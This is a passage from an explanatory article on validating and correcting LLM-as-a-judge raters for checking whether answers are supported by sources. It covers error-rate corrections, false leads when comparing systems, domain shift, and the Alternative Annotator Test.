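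Maximizing balanced accuracy made the scores worse because balanced accuracy gives both labels equal weight, while the score depends mostly on the more common label. A good rater with a TPR and TNR of 0.90 will flag about 12% of claims when only 3% are unsupported. Balanced accuracy is still a sensible measure for choosing a rater if the developer then corrects the score.

The matching threshold relies on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelling out, so it should do worse on a system that is much better or worse than the one used to fit it. Even in this experiment, the worst error on the business descriptions averaged 13 points across the repetitions. The experiment also covers only one rater, and the method can't be used with a rater that returns only "yes" or "no", because there is no threshold to adjust.

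### When a correction doesn't transfer

Comparisons between systems are especially prone to error. If a developer corrects two systems' scores with the same TPR and TNR, the corrected difference is the reported difference divided by TPR + TNR − 1 (Youden's J). Any false difference the rater introduced grows by the same factor.

Fiedler shows that this can go badly wrong. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. The same arithmetic applies when a rater judges whether a source supports an answer. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

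| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval was far from the true value. The rater's J was close to zero on Gemma's answers and much higher on Qwen's, which was a clear warning against using one correction for both. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so there was no such warning, but the shared correction still showed a lead for Qwen that didn't exist. When two systems are nearly tied, a small difference in the rater's errors between them is enough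 to produce a false lead.

PPI++ did best, but its interval for biology just misses the true value. When J is close to zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled sample, which can be unrepresentative by chance. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result. Reports should also state whether the systems share labels, how many labels there are, and each system's TPR, TNR and J with intervals.

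A change of subject or format can do similar damage. The ARES raters still worked after moderate changes. One trained on search questions and then used on a fact-checking dataset judged answer relevance correctly only 28% of the time, yet tau after the correction was 0.89. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the raters failed after larger changes, with a tau of 0.33 for other languages, 0.28 for computer code and 0.38 for extracting facts from text.

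The work needed to re-validate a rater depends on what has changed. If developers change the rater or its prompt, they can run the new version on the old labelled answers and calculate new error rates without more human labelling. They need new labels for a new system or a new type of document. They also need them after a large change in the length of the sources or in how the system writes its answers, since both affect a rater's errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo underestimated errors on interviews but overestimated them on council meetings, which suggests that a rater should be checked again even on material that looks similar.

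A small check can detect a large drop in a rater's TNR. If 100 new answers include 20 unsupported ones and the rater flags only 6 of them, its TNR is between about 0.15 and 0.52, so a correction based on 0.60 is no longer safe. The same check would probably miss a drop from 0.60 to 0.50, which is enough to move rater A's corrected score by 4 points.

### May the rater replace a person?

Sometimes a developer wants to decide whether to use the rater, not to correct its scores. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a rule for this decision. The rater and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the rater each agree with the remaining people.

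Suppose that, out of 100 items, the rater agrees with the other people better than the first person does on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Ties count for both, so the rater does at least as well as the person on 88% of items and the person does at least as well as the rater on 92%, which puts the rater 4 percentage points behind. Because the rater is cheaper than a person, the test allows it a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The rater counts as beating the first person if it is significantly less than ε behind, which it is here for ε = 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not for ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09).

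The test repeats this for every person, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the multiple comparisons. A rater passes if it beats at least half of the people. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the datasets, but results varied widely between tasks. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually helped, while asking the model to reason step by step often made it worse.

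As the example shows, a rater can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The test deliberately allows this loss of accuracy in exchange for lower cost, and the choice of ε can determine whether a rater passes. A rater can also pass more easily if it is compared with careless people, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the people agree with each other.

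Skewed labels are a bigger problem for entailment raters. In one of the ten datasets, people rated news summaries on qualities including consistency with the article, which is close to entailment. They gave the top consistency score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small and generally weak model, passed the test on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave top scores only about 30% of the time. A rater that nearly always outputs "supported" could pass for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and developers whose answers are mostly supported should use it.

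The test doesn't measure the rater's TPR, TNR or bias. All 12 items on which the rater did worse could be wrong acceptances, which would inflate a system's score. A rater that passes may therefore still need a correction, and a correction can also make it possible to use a rater that fails. The test also can't detect a mistake that all the people share, because it treats their collective judgement as the truth. A pass applies only to the kind of material tested, and Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately.

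*AltRA-Test* (2026) compares a model with human raters without requiring the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.
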